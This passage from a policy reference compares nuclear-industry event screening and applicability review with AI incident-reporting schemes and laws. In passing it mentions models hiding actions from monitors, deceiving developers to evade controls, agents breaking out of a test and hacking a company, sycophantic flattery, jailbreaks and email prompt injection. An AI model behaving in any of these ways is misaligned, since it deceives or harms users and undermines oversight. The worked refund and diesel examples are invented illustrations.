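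In the second example, a maintenance crew leaves a wrench inside the main turbine, which drives the generator. After the restart the wrench damages several blades. The operators shut the reactor down in the normal way, no safety equipment is involved, and repairs take six weeks.

INPO's reviewer would mark this event as conditionally significant, because the shutdown lasted more than 10 days and the turbine needed major repairs. The event is also highly generic, since a crew can leave a tool in any make of turbine. It would therefore have a good chance of reaching detailed analysis. At the NRC, it would most likely stay at Level 1. The Clearinghouse could argue that the mistake is generic, but under LIC-401 the programme is not expected to resolve issues of low safety significance.

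| Invented event | INPO, 1982 criteria | NRC, 2019 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel unavailable for 28 days | Probably not significant | Candidate for Level 2 |
| Wrench in the turbine | Conditionally significant | Probably Level 1 |

INPO and the NRC differed over the turbine because they have different purposes. INPO wanted SEE-IN to help keep plants running as well as safe, so an expensive shutdown counted. The NRC is responsible for safety.

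The diesel example shows a weakness in using a risk threshold to decide which events to share with other plants. If the plant had four diesels instead of two, losing one would have added less risk, and the event might have fallen below one in a million. The lesson would still have been that an operator can leave this valve closed for a month without anyone noticing. The calculation measures how dangerous the event was at that plant, which depends heavily on site-specific details. It doesn't measure how many other plants have the same valve and the same gap in their checks. The NRC's qualitative criteria can make up for this, but only if someone on the team thinks to consider more than the risk estimate.

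### Patterns among dismissed events

Screening reports one at a time can miss a problem that is obvious when the reports are read together. American plants have 234 emergency diesels. Suppose 40 of them contain the same type of relay, and each relay fails about once in 20 years. A plant with two of these diesels would see a failure roughly once a decade, while the central body would receive two reports a year. Each report would describe a single failure in a system with a backup, so INPO's reviewer would have grounds to dismiss each one. But if the relays are failing because of age, both diesels at one plant could fail in the same power cut.

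A second reviewer offers little protection against this. If two reviewers each missed one significant report in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. With the relays, both would be following the same criterion, so their mistakes would not be independent. The shared sheet has the same effect as the shared training at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

INPO knew that events that were unimportant alone could matter in combination. It kept old reports on a computer so that analysts could search for repeats, and every six months it published a summary of trends across all events, including those it had dismissed. It also relied on reviewers to notice when a problem looked familiar, which works best if the same people stay in the job.

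At the NRC, an analysis team and technical review groups of specialists from across the agency look for trends. Two of these groups cover diesels, one for electrical problems and one for mechanical ones. When the NRC Office of the Inspector General contacted the 14 people on the membership list, one had left the agency in 2022 and nine did not know they were members. Another had not worked in the listed office for about eight years and had never evaluated a diesel event. Of the three who knew they belonged, one was new and one received reports by email with no guidance on what to do with them. The groups were supposed to write annual reports, but the auditors could not find any on the internal website.

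The agency continued its trend analysis of diesel findings during this time, so the subject still received some attention. But the specialists' job was to spot technical similarities that a count of findings would not show, such as the same relay appearing in reports from different plants. In its response, the NRC said it had begun checking the groups' membership lists and would write instructions for their work.

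### Too many reports

A central body could avoid dismissing anything important by passing on every report, but its readers would then have to sort through them all themselves. At 20 minutes a report, reading 5,000 a year takes about 1,670 hours, most of one engineer's working year. Reading 200 takes less than two weeks. Neither figure includes time to check the plant.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to ensure that staff did not routinely receive unimportant information "in such volume that it would obscure priority information", but it did not limit the number of reports. Plants also had to pass on urgent information without waiting for the next training course, and to hold back contradictory information until someone had resolved the conflict.

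The last two aims conflict, since early notices are more often wrong. INPO's two grades of notice were a reasonable compromise. It sent the early report to each utility's technical contact, who could treat it as provisional, and issued recommendations only after the analysis. The colours helped readers decide what to look at first. INPO also advised utilities to rely mainly on their own plants, their suppliers, the NRC and SEE-IN, since most other sources repeated the same events later and in less detail.

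Sending reports only to people with a relevant job also reduces the load. NRC staff can sign up for messages on particular technical subjects, so the Clearinghouse can share a report about diesels without sending it to everyone. This depends on accurate lists and on recipients who know what they are supposed to do, and the diesel groups had neither. It can also fail when a lesson applies to more than one subject. Someone who signed up for pumps might never see a report about a diesel relay that is also used to start pumps.

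### How much reaches the IRS

An event usually passes through a plant's own review and a national coordinator's selection before it reaches the IRS, so the IRS receives few reports. The NEA counted 258 for 2012 to 2014, and the NEA and IAEA counted 246 for 2015 to 2017. That is a little over 80 a year, or about one for every five of the roughly 440 reactors in the world at the time. The 2015–2017 volume appears to be the latest in the series, though its chart of yearly totals extends to 2018, when countries submitted 77 reports.

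Countries used to submit more reports. The yearly total peaked at 231 in 1985, fell to 63 in 2002 and has mostly been between 75 and 100 since 2006. Membership did not fall in the same way. The 2020 volume lists 35 participating countries, and the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* gives 37 for 2022. The totals alone don't show whether plants had fewer serious events or coordinators became more selective or less diligent, and the NEA and IAEA warn against treating them as a measure of safety.

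Coordinators also discuss events in person. At a meeting in France in autumn 2025, they heard more than 20 presentations on recent events, according to the NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025). One aim was to help them judge whether similar events could happen in their own countries.

Some of the events reported between 2015 and 2017 closely resembled earlier ones. The NEA and IAEA concluded that plants had apparently not always carried out the earlier corrective actions properly. Stricter or looser screening would probably have made little difference in those cases, because the lessons were already in the database.

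## Exchange among AI developers and deployers

INPO collects thousands of reports a year for American nuclear plants and picks out those that matter beyond the site where they occurred. AI has no equivalent organisation. Six large developers share some information privately, laws in the European Union and a few American states require the worst incidents to be reported to governments, and public databases collect incidents covered in the news. Deployers greatly outnumber developers but have a small part in these arrangements.

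### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. The Forum described the agreement in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

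The agreement lets members share three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get it past its safeguards) or the effects of tampering with its training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, along with clues about who is behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, or its ability to act with little human control.

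The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses for what members learn: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal policies, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in a member's own systems. All nine are limited to safety and security, so a company may not use a competitor's report to build a better product.

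In February 2026 the Forum published a progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared all three kinds of information, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. It planned to try sharing with developers outside the Forum.

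The progress report does not include the number of items shared, the names of the members who shared them, or an example of a fault that one member fixed because of another's warning. The May brief mentions "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, had already found in November 2025 that details of the agreement's use were unclear. NEA and IAEA also keep IRS reports confidential, but they have published yearly totals, and a total seems unlikely to help an attacker.

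One use of the channel became public in April 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information through the Forum about attempts to copy its models by training other models on their answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Anthropic and Google were reportedly doing the same. Copying costs all three companies money, and they can report it without admitting a mistake. A developer that reports its own failure, however, bears the embarrassment alone, while its competitors get most of the benefit.

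### Ordinary malfunctions and training mistakes

The agreement's wording is broader than its apparent purpose. It includes weaknesses that may compromise a model's "intended functionality". Read literally, this would cover the error in the invented refund example, where the model took a blank record to mean that a parcel was lost. However, members would probably not share that error, because the Forum's examples of weaknesses all involve attempts to get past a model's safeguards or corrupt it, and the announcement limits sharing to major risks to national security and public safety.

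Whether a developer can report a training mistake depends on what the model learned. If a badly designed reward taught it to hide its actions from monitors, the developer could reasonably report this as a capability of concern, and safe model development is one of the permitted uses. GPT-4o's flattery of users in 2025 fits less well because, although it may have been bad for some of them, it had little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. Yet other developers use similar training methods and could have made the same mistake.

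The agreement therefore selects information mainly by how much harm it could lead to, and much less by how many other developers might have the same problem. The NRC's risk threshold had a similar weakness with the diesel generators. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together the teams that work on a particular risk and gives them information they can act on, which makes them more likely to keep taking part. That is plausible for a young scheme among competitors, but ordinary malfunctions then need another channel.

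### What the law requires

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the resulting harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists the four kinds: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 73 of the Act requires incidents to be reported within 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

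Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, and the EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to meet it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the code must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective actions. Like the nuclear rules, the code allows a quick first report but requires a fuller one later.

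California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies California's definition of a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
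- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

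Only the last of these can apply before anyone comes to harm, and its threshold is high. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026 and hacked another company, a California official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Both laws also exclude models trained with 10²⁶ or fewer computing operations, however capable they are.

| Law or code | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Must the recipient pass lessons to other developers? |
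|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | No |

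Illinois has a similar law that also starts in January 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The last column of the table matters most to other developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. In California, the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, CalMatters (2025) explained. The state will instead send an annual summary to the governor and the legislature, with the first due on 1 January 2027.

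The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows New York's office to forward reports to other government bodies. From 2028, the office must also publish an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents, or at least send one to the governor and legislative leaders. So few incidents will qualify that this information may fill only a sentence or two. If other developers read only that a model deceived its developer last year, they would not know which training method or monitor to check.

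Even New York's full reports may contain little that another site could use. The reporting form must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require developers to report the model version, the cause or the fix.

New York could improve on this without a new law. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), the office may consider further requirements about "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The comma makes the phrase ambiguous, but on either reading the office could ask developers how they will share what they learn. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators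 already use. That would help regulators notice patterns, but someone would still have to turn them into warnings for companies.

### Plans for sharing between countries

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

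Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had made a more specific proposal two weeks earlier. He wants interested countries to run a pilot of secure ways to share incident reports before they agree on a wider framework. In The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, he compares the idea to aviation, where investigators study near misses. The pilot would cover near misses and draw lessons from businesses and governments that use advanced models, as well as from the companies that train them. If countries take it up, deployers would have a larger role than under the Paris Call or the American laws.

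### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors approve them. The database covers alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD runs a monitor that searches news reports. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, also takes submissions.

These databases define incidents broadly, but they depend largely on what becomes public. A journalist may learn that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but rarely gets its system prompt or activity logs. The AI Incident Database offers several systems for classifying causes and harms, but Sidhu and colleagues note that its editors have not applied any of them to the whole collection. A developer that searches by cause will therefore miss some relevant incidents.

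Another difficulty is that one incident often produces many articles, which editors link by hand. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tried to speed this up, using 3,805 reports about 815 incidents. Their software converts the text of a new report and of every known incident into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, compares the lists, and shows the editor the closest matches first.

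The researchers trained several models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on reports they had held back. Models based on meaning did better than older methods based on matching words. Adding the full description to the title raised scores by 15 to 25 percentage points, though the description's length made little difference. Results kept improving as the training data grew.

This should save editors time, but finding several reports of one event is easier than finding different events with a common cause. The researchers' example is a pair of articles about a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. Both mention Amazon, New Jersey and the repellent. Suppose that the faulty connector behind the shop's wrong refunds also made an airline's agent cancel valid bookings. The two stories would have few details in common, and the journalists might not have heard of the connector.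 The database has a category for "variants", events with similar causes, harms and systems, but editors can use it only if the reports give the cause.

### How deployers learn about a fault

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can often fix a fault for every deployer at once. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2025, when it withdrew a version that flattered users and restored an earlier one. When a nuclear supplier's part is faulty, somebody has to visit each plant and replace it.

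But deployers cannot learn from a central fix what the model did before it. If a faulty version ran for three weeks, a bank that used it to summarise complaints may need to check the summaries from those weeks. To do so, the bank needs to know the version, the dates and the symptoms. Developers can send these details by email or put them in their release notes, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them to. American nuclear suppliers, by contrast, must report defects, usually in public.

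New York requires a developer to publish some information when it releases a new or substantially changed model, including the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A deployer can read this before choosing a model, but if the developer later discovers a fault, the law does not require it to update the information.

Companies that sign the EU code must also give deployers, users and others a clear way to report incidents to them. This is useful because automatic monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A developer that receives the same complaint from a shop and an airline is well placed to see that the model is at fault. The developer can then mostly decide for itself whether to warn its other customers.

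Deployers of open models, which anyone can download, are harder to reach. The developer may not know who has a copy, and can't replace the copies if something is wrong. For this and related reasons, Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that covers open models and agents. They mention a University of Toronto demonstration in which freely available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Reports from the largest developers alone would not cover such cases.

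The closest thing to a plan for warning deployers came in August 2026, when a group of more than 120 technology organisations, convened by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft includes confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and joint analysis of models, tools, monitoring, human operations and suppliers. SAFE could also publish reusable tests and recommended settings. No single vendor would control its findings. SAFE is close to INPO's model, but it is mainly about security and in August was still a draft open to comment.

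### Screening before anyone reports

INPO collected reports first and then decided which deserved a closer look. AI schemes do most of their screening earlier, by defining what counts as a reportable incident. If a developer decides that an incident doesn't fit the definition, no outside body hears about it.

Nuclear reports are filtered too. American plants apply legal criteria before they file a report, and national coordinators select what goes to the IRS. But the nuclear criteria cover many events that turn out to be minor, whereas the American AI laws mostly require reports only for deaths, injuries or something close to a catastrophe. Three incidents from earlier in this reference show the effect of this difference.

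| Incident | Forum agreement | EU serious incident | California and New York | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop agent's 340 wrong refunds (invented) | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes, if it became public |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Probably not | Only if it led to one of the listed harms | No | Yes, if someone alleged harm |
| Hidden email instructions that worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot | Probably | Not without harm | No | Perhaps, as a possible future harm |

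When a company screens its own incidents before sharing them, it decides whether they matter to other companies. It knows the incidents best, but it knows little about other companies' systems and may have reasons to keep quiet. INPO's second reviewers double-checked dismissals, but nobody outside the company can do that here because the dismissed incidents are never shared.

Patterns are also harder to find, because AI developers have no central archive of minor incidents like the one INPO keeps. If ten developers each decide that a brief monitoring failure falls below the reporting threshold, nobody will learn that it happened ten times.

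### Narrow definitions or near misses

The Frontier Model Forum argues that laws should define reportable incidents narrowly. Under a broad definition, authorities would receive so many reports that they might overlook the serious ones, and if the definition were also vague, companies would interpret it differently and nobody could compare their reports. The Forum accepts that near misses can matter for safety, but considers voluntary sharing a better way to learn from them. It also fears that a broad legal duty to report would make companies more cautious about what they share voluntarily.

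The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they would benefit from a narrow reporting requirement. The concern about volume is still fair, and the NRC shared it after Three Mile Island. AI could produce far more reports than nuclear power, since a single fault may recur millions of times. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. One report per fault, with an estimate of how often it occurred, would usually be enough for sharing lessons.

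GovAI takes the opposite view and wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports in SAFE. An agent that tests the limits of its access and fails will not make the news, but other companies with similar agents would want to know about it.

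The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels, but its own channel covers only three kinds of information and six companies. A near miss that involves neither a security weakness nor a dangerous capability has no obvious reporting channel. Under a narrow legal definition, nobody collects such cases unless the Forum widens its agreement or something like SAFE starts work.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, offers a way to include near misses without making the definition of an incident vague. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, with evidence for each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of the claims. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur break into a secure network, and an amateur almost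 does so with the model's help. The developer would have to report this within 24 hours, even though the attack failed.

Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would check a specific claim, which is easier than judging whether an event was "serious". The proposal also deals with the missing last column of the legal table, since a government agency could require every relevant developer to make the improvements an investigation recommends. However, the developer writes the claims, so it may not recognise a kind of incident it never considered. The proposal is also limited to national security, so it would not cover the shop's refunds.

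A two-level system would address much of the Forum's concern about volume. Developers would report severe incidents quickly to a government and send short reports of near misses to a central body with enough staff to screen them. Those who report near misses would need some protection, because companies have several reasons not to report.

### Reasons not to share, and possible remedies

A developer may worry that a regulator or a court will use its report against it. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Failing to follow its own published safety framework is a violation, so a developer's honest incident report could become evidence against it. Reports are exempt from public records requests, which keeps them from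 journalists, but the office can still send them to the attorney general.

Voluntary sharing can also create a legal duty. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can start running when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and it might learn this from another company at a Frontier Model Forum meeting. The Forum therefore wants lawmakers to ensure that taking part in an exchange does not trigger reporting requirements. GovAI proposes trial "safe harbours", which would give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Too much protection would let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting its own mistakes. One compromise would bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove a violation by other means.

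Antitrust law is a concern because the companies are competitors, and sharing their plans could lead them to coordinate prices or product launches. A report on a failed training run, for example, could reveal when the next model is due. To address this, the Forum lists permitted subjects and uses and has legal procedures for each exchange. Antitrust concerns may be one reason its scope is so narrow. A central body could make wider sharing safer if developers reported to it separately and it passed on the lesson without the business details.

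Developers may also hold back to protect trade secrets, since explaining why a model failed may reveal how they trained it. California and New York address this by leaving trade secrets out of their annual reports. CalMatters notes that companies often use the trade secret label to avoid sharing information about their models. The Forum instead relies on confidentiality and restrictions on use, which let members include more detail in what they share. Developers could also often describe the lesson without releasing their data or code, for instance by warning that rewarding users' approval made a model flatter them.

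Finally, a report can help attackers, because a jailbreak described in enough detail for a deployer to test can also be used by a criminal. Software companies commonly fix a flaw before publishing it, but Krell points out that an agent's misbehaviour often has no patch. The Forum restricts sensitive material to its members and plans to share more widely some tools that it considers too dangerous to publish. For everyone else, a notice can recommend a precaution without describing the attack. "Do not let agents that read outside email delete files" protects a deployer without revealing the wording of the attack, although the deployer has to take the warning on trust.

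## Deciding at the receiving site whether a report applies

When a report reaches another site, the staff there have to decide whether the same thing could happen to them. This applicability review depends on their knowledge of what they have installed and how they use it. They lose some hours checking if they wrongly decide that a report applies, but if they wrongly decide that it doesn't, they file it and the warning has no effect.

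The IAEA has published two checklists for the task. One has seven items and is in the IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, the current safety guide, which dates from 2018. The other has ten and is in the IAEA's *Best Practices in Identifying, Reporting and Screening Operating Experience* (2008), a longer collection of advice from people who work in the field. Most of the items fit under four questions:

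1. Do we have this component or model?
2. Could the same cause arise here in another form?
3. Would our defences stop it?
4. How do we know?

Suppose a hotel chain receives the notice about the online shop's wrong refunds. The notice described a connector that returned blank records without an error, a model that interpreted the blanks as lost parcels, and an agent that could issue refunds without approval. The hotel chain has an AI agent that changes bookings and can refund guests up to $200. It runs on a different model and looks up bookings through different software.

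### Do we have this component or model?

The quickest check is to look for the report's part number or model version in the site's own equipment list, but a report can still apply when the list shows no match. Manufacturers put the same relay inside many products, and the list may name only the product. A company that buys a ready-made customer assistant may not know which model runs inside it, and the vendor may have changed the model since the sale. In both cases the reviewer should ask the supplier.

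The hotel chain asks its suppliers and confirms that it has neither the connector nor the model. Even so, the safety guide warns against dismissing a report only because the design differs. The older IAEA guide goes further, stating that the type of plant or supplier is usually not the main factor in whether a report applies. Training, procedures, attitudes, materials and widely used components tend to matter more. Reviewers should look for similarities they can learn from rather than reasons to reject the report.

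This advice is based on experience rather than a count of how often sites correctly decided whether a report applied, and following it will create some unnecessary work. The IAEA keeps the work proportionate by matching the depth of analysis to the event's importance and to how much the site could prevent by learning from it.

### Could the same cause arise here in another form?

In one example from the IAEA's older guide, a worker cleaned the top of a battery cell with a paper tissue soaked in white spirit. The cell exploded, but the worker was unhurt. Vigorous rubbing with such a tissue could produce a static charge of 12,000 volts. The plant changed its instructions to allow only plain or soapy water.

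The cause was the cleaning method, so the event concerns anyone who cleans similar batteries with a solvent, whether in a nuclear plant, a hospital or a data centre. A reviewer who reads it as a fault in one make of battery will probably find that the plant doesn't have that make, and could wrongly conclude that the report doesn't apply. One way to avoid this mistake is to restate the cause without product names, then look for anything at the site that fits.

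A reviewer can use the two checklists to decide where to look, including the site's environment, its working practices, what managers expect of staff, and how the site trains people and writes procedures. In another of the IAEA's examples, an operator meant to test a steam valve on a plant's second reactor but closed the matching valve on the first, because the controls for both were on the same platform. The type of reactor hardly matters, so a reviewer should look for any place where staff work on one of two identical things and could easily touch the other. For example, an engineer might have the live system and the test system open in neighbouring windows.

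The hotel chain's reviewer rewrites the shop's case as "an agent treated missing data as a fact and paid money because of it". She then asks what the booking software returns when it is overloaded. It returns an empty list, the same result it gives for a guest who has no booking. The hotel's agent therefore can't tell an overload from a missing booking, and it could make the same mistake.

### Would our defences stop it?

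A site may have the same weakness and still be safe because something else would stop the event. The reviewer has to check that this defence would work in the conditions where it would be needed. For example, a fire pump does not protect against a fire that cuts the pump's power. If the defence is a person, the reviewer also needs to know how long that person would take to notice the problem.

It helps to assume that the event has happened at the receiving site and then work out how. The IAEA wants reviewers to consider what combination of unfortunate circumstances could cause a similar event at their own plant. This works better than asking "could it happen here?", because people who are proud of their plant will tend to say no. It also helps to compare the actions the reporting site took afterwards with what the receiving site already has.

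At the hotel chain, a person must approve refunds above $200, and the finance department gets an alert when refunds pass $5,000 in a day. The shop had no alert, so the hotel chain is better protected, but it could still lose $5,000 through 25 wrong refunds of $200 each before anyone looked.

### How do we know?

A reviewer can answer each of these questions from memory, from documents, by inspection or with a test. A manual describes how the maker meant the equipment to work, an inspection shows what the site actually has, and a test shows what it does. Nuclear plants can't always test, because disconnecting a power line at a running reactor would create a new risk. Deployers of AI agents can usually test in a copy of the system with little effort.

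The hotel chain runs 50 test conversations in which the booking software returns an empty list. In 41 of them, the agent asks the guest to phone the hotel. In the other nine, it concludes that the hotel has cancelled the booking and pays a refund. The notice therefore applies to the hotel chain, even though the chain and the shop have no products in common.

If the agent had paid in none of the 50 conversations, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. On a weekend with 1,000 empty lists, that rate would mean about 60 wrong refunds. The number of tests should therefore depend on how often the condition occurs and how much each failure costs.

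The vendor needs a month to make its software return an error message. Until then, the hotel chain requires a person to approve any refund that follows an empty list. The IAEA recommends considering such interim measures whenever the permanent correction will take a long time.

### Who should do the review

The IAEA assigns the review to an experienced team whose members understand both the equipment and human and organisational factors. The team needs authority to assign follow-up work to others. In its older guide, the IAEA advises against letting one person decide, because an individual may dismiss something important. A coordinator can sort the reports beforehand, and each department can name a contact to help with screening and follow up. At many plants, the committee meets weekly and holds extra meetings for urgent events.

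A mixed team is useful because people tend to notice the part of a report that concerns their own field. An electrical engineer may read about a misunderstood gauge and think only of the gauge. According to the IAEA, 60 to 65 percent of the root causes of events typically involve human factors, so a team of equipment specialists could miss much that is relevant. It is also sensible not to leave the decision to the department that would pay for the repair.

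A company with several plants may have a central group decide which reports apply to each plant, but the group will know less about a plant than the staff there, so it needs someone on site to confirm what is installed. When a report lacks a detail, the reviewers should contact the plant that wrote it.

Few deployers of AI agents could set up such a committee, but two people can do much of its work if one knows how the agent was set up and the other knows the business. At the hotel chain, judging the risk took both the engineer, who knows that overloaded booking software returns an empty list, and the reservations manager, who knows that this happens every Friday in summer.

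### What a "not applicable" verdict needs

If a site decides that an outside event is significant but doesn't apply, the IAEA wants it to document the reason. The record lets others check the reasoning, for instance in a later safety assessment or after a similar event. In its older guide, the IAEA also warns against closing a report just because the committee has seen a similar one before. The earlier lesson may not have worked, and the new report may suggest a better response.

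"Different design" is a weak reason for deciding that a report doesn't apply, because it doesn't explain why the difference would prevent the event. A useful record includes the difference that matters, the evidence for it, who checked it, and what would make the site reconsider. Recording what would make the site reconsider is especially important for AI, because a deployer may change its model or give its agent new permissions several times a year, and each change could make an earlier decision wrong.

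The hotel chain has a second assistant, which answers questions about breakfast and parking. Its record for that assistant could be as short as this:

> The notice about wrong refunds after blank records does not apply to the website assistant, because the assistant cannot see bookings or make payments. We checked its account permissions on 3 March, then asked it for a refund 20 times in the test system. It had no means of paying one. The website engineer and the reservations manager reviewed this decision. We will look again if anyone gives the assistant access to bookings or payments.

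The permissions are stronger evidence than the 20 requests. A model might refuse 20 times and agree on the 21st, but it can't make a payment without access to the payment system.

### Putting a number on applicability

Risk analysts who estimate how often a rare event will happen at a particular plant have to use events from other plants and decide how relevant those events are.

*NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) describes a large US pool of such data, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. Plants report equipment failures to an INPO database that covers more than a million devices. The laboratory's engineers sort the failures they need into standard categories, and a second engineer checks each entry. The laboratory then publishes industry-wide averages.

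Common-cause failures, in which one cause affects several components, are treated separately. An event must meet four conditions to count as one. First, at least two components must fail, be degraded, or have a defect that would make them fail when needed. Second, the failures must occur close enough together to put the safety function in doubt. Third, they must share a single cause and have a factor linking the components. Fourth, they must lie within the defined limits of those components.

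An industry average treats every event as equally relevant to every plant. An analyst studying one plant can instead give each event a weight between 0 and 1 by judging how likely the same cause would have been to have the same effect there. In the following invented example, the industry has had five events in 200 reactor-years in which a single cause disabled both of a plant's emergency diesel generators.

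| What disabled both diesels | Situation at the analyst's plant | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Water in a shared fuel tank | It has the same kind of shared tank | 1 |
| A technician set a relay wrongly on both | The relays differ, but one technician still sets both | 0.5 |
| Heaters failed and the fuel thickened in the cold | It has heaters, which may be on one circuit | 0.5 |
| A river flooded both diesel rooms | It is on high ground, but a large water pipe passes the rooms | 0.1 |
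| Mussels blocked the seawater that cooled both | Air cools its diesels | 0 |

The weights add up to 2.1 "effective" events:

> weighted rate = 2.1 / 200 = 0.0105 a year
>
> unweighted rate = 5 / 200 = 0.025 a year

The weighted rate is equivalent to one event in about 95 years, and the unweighted rate to one in 40.

The plant has run for ten years without such an event. From that record alone, the analyst would estimate a rate of zero, which is hard to believe after so short a time. The analyst can use Bayesian statistics to combine the record with the other plants' experience, starting with a range of plausible rates, called a prior, and adjusting it as evidence comes in.

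Here the prior is a gamma distribution, written Gamma(0.5, 47.6). It works as if the analyst had seen half an event in 47.6 years, and its average is 0.5 / 47.6, or 0.0105. The analyst chose the second number to match the weighted rate. The small first number keeps the prior weak, so that the plant's own experience can change it noticeably. To update the estimate, the analyst adds the plant's events to the first number and its years to the second:

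> (0.5 + 0) / (47.6 + 10) ≈ 0.0087 a year

If the plant had had one event in those ten years, the result would have been 1.5 / 57.6, or about 0.026. The 200 must not already include those ten years, or the analyst would count them twice.

The weights affected the estimate much more than the plant's own record did. They reduced it from 0.025 to 0.0105, and ten quiet years then reduced it only to 0.0087. Yet the weights rest almost entirely on judgement. A more cautious analyst might replace the two weights of 0.5 with 0.8 and the 0.1 with 0.3, which would give a final estimate of 0.0112. A less cautious one might choose 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which would give 0.0061. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the prior, which has 90 percent of its probability between about 0.00004 and 0.04 a year, but it could still matter if a decision depends on a fixed threshold.

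Checking facts could replace some of this judgement. The heater event has a weight of 0.5 because the analyst doesn't know whether the heaters share a circuit, which an electrician could find out in an hour. If the heaters do share a circuit, the weight should be close to 1 and the weighted rate rises to 0.013; if they don't, the weight should be close to 0 and the rate falls to 0.008. The technician's error still requires judgement, because no inspection can show whether someone will repeat a mistake.

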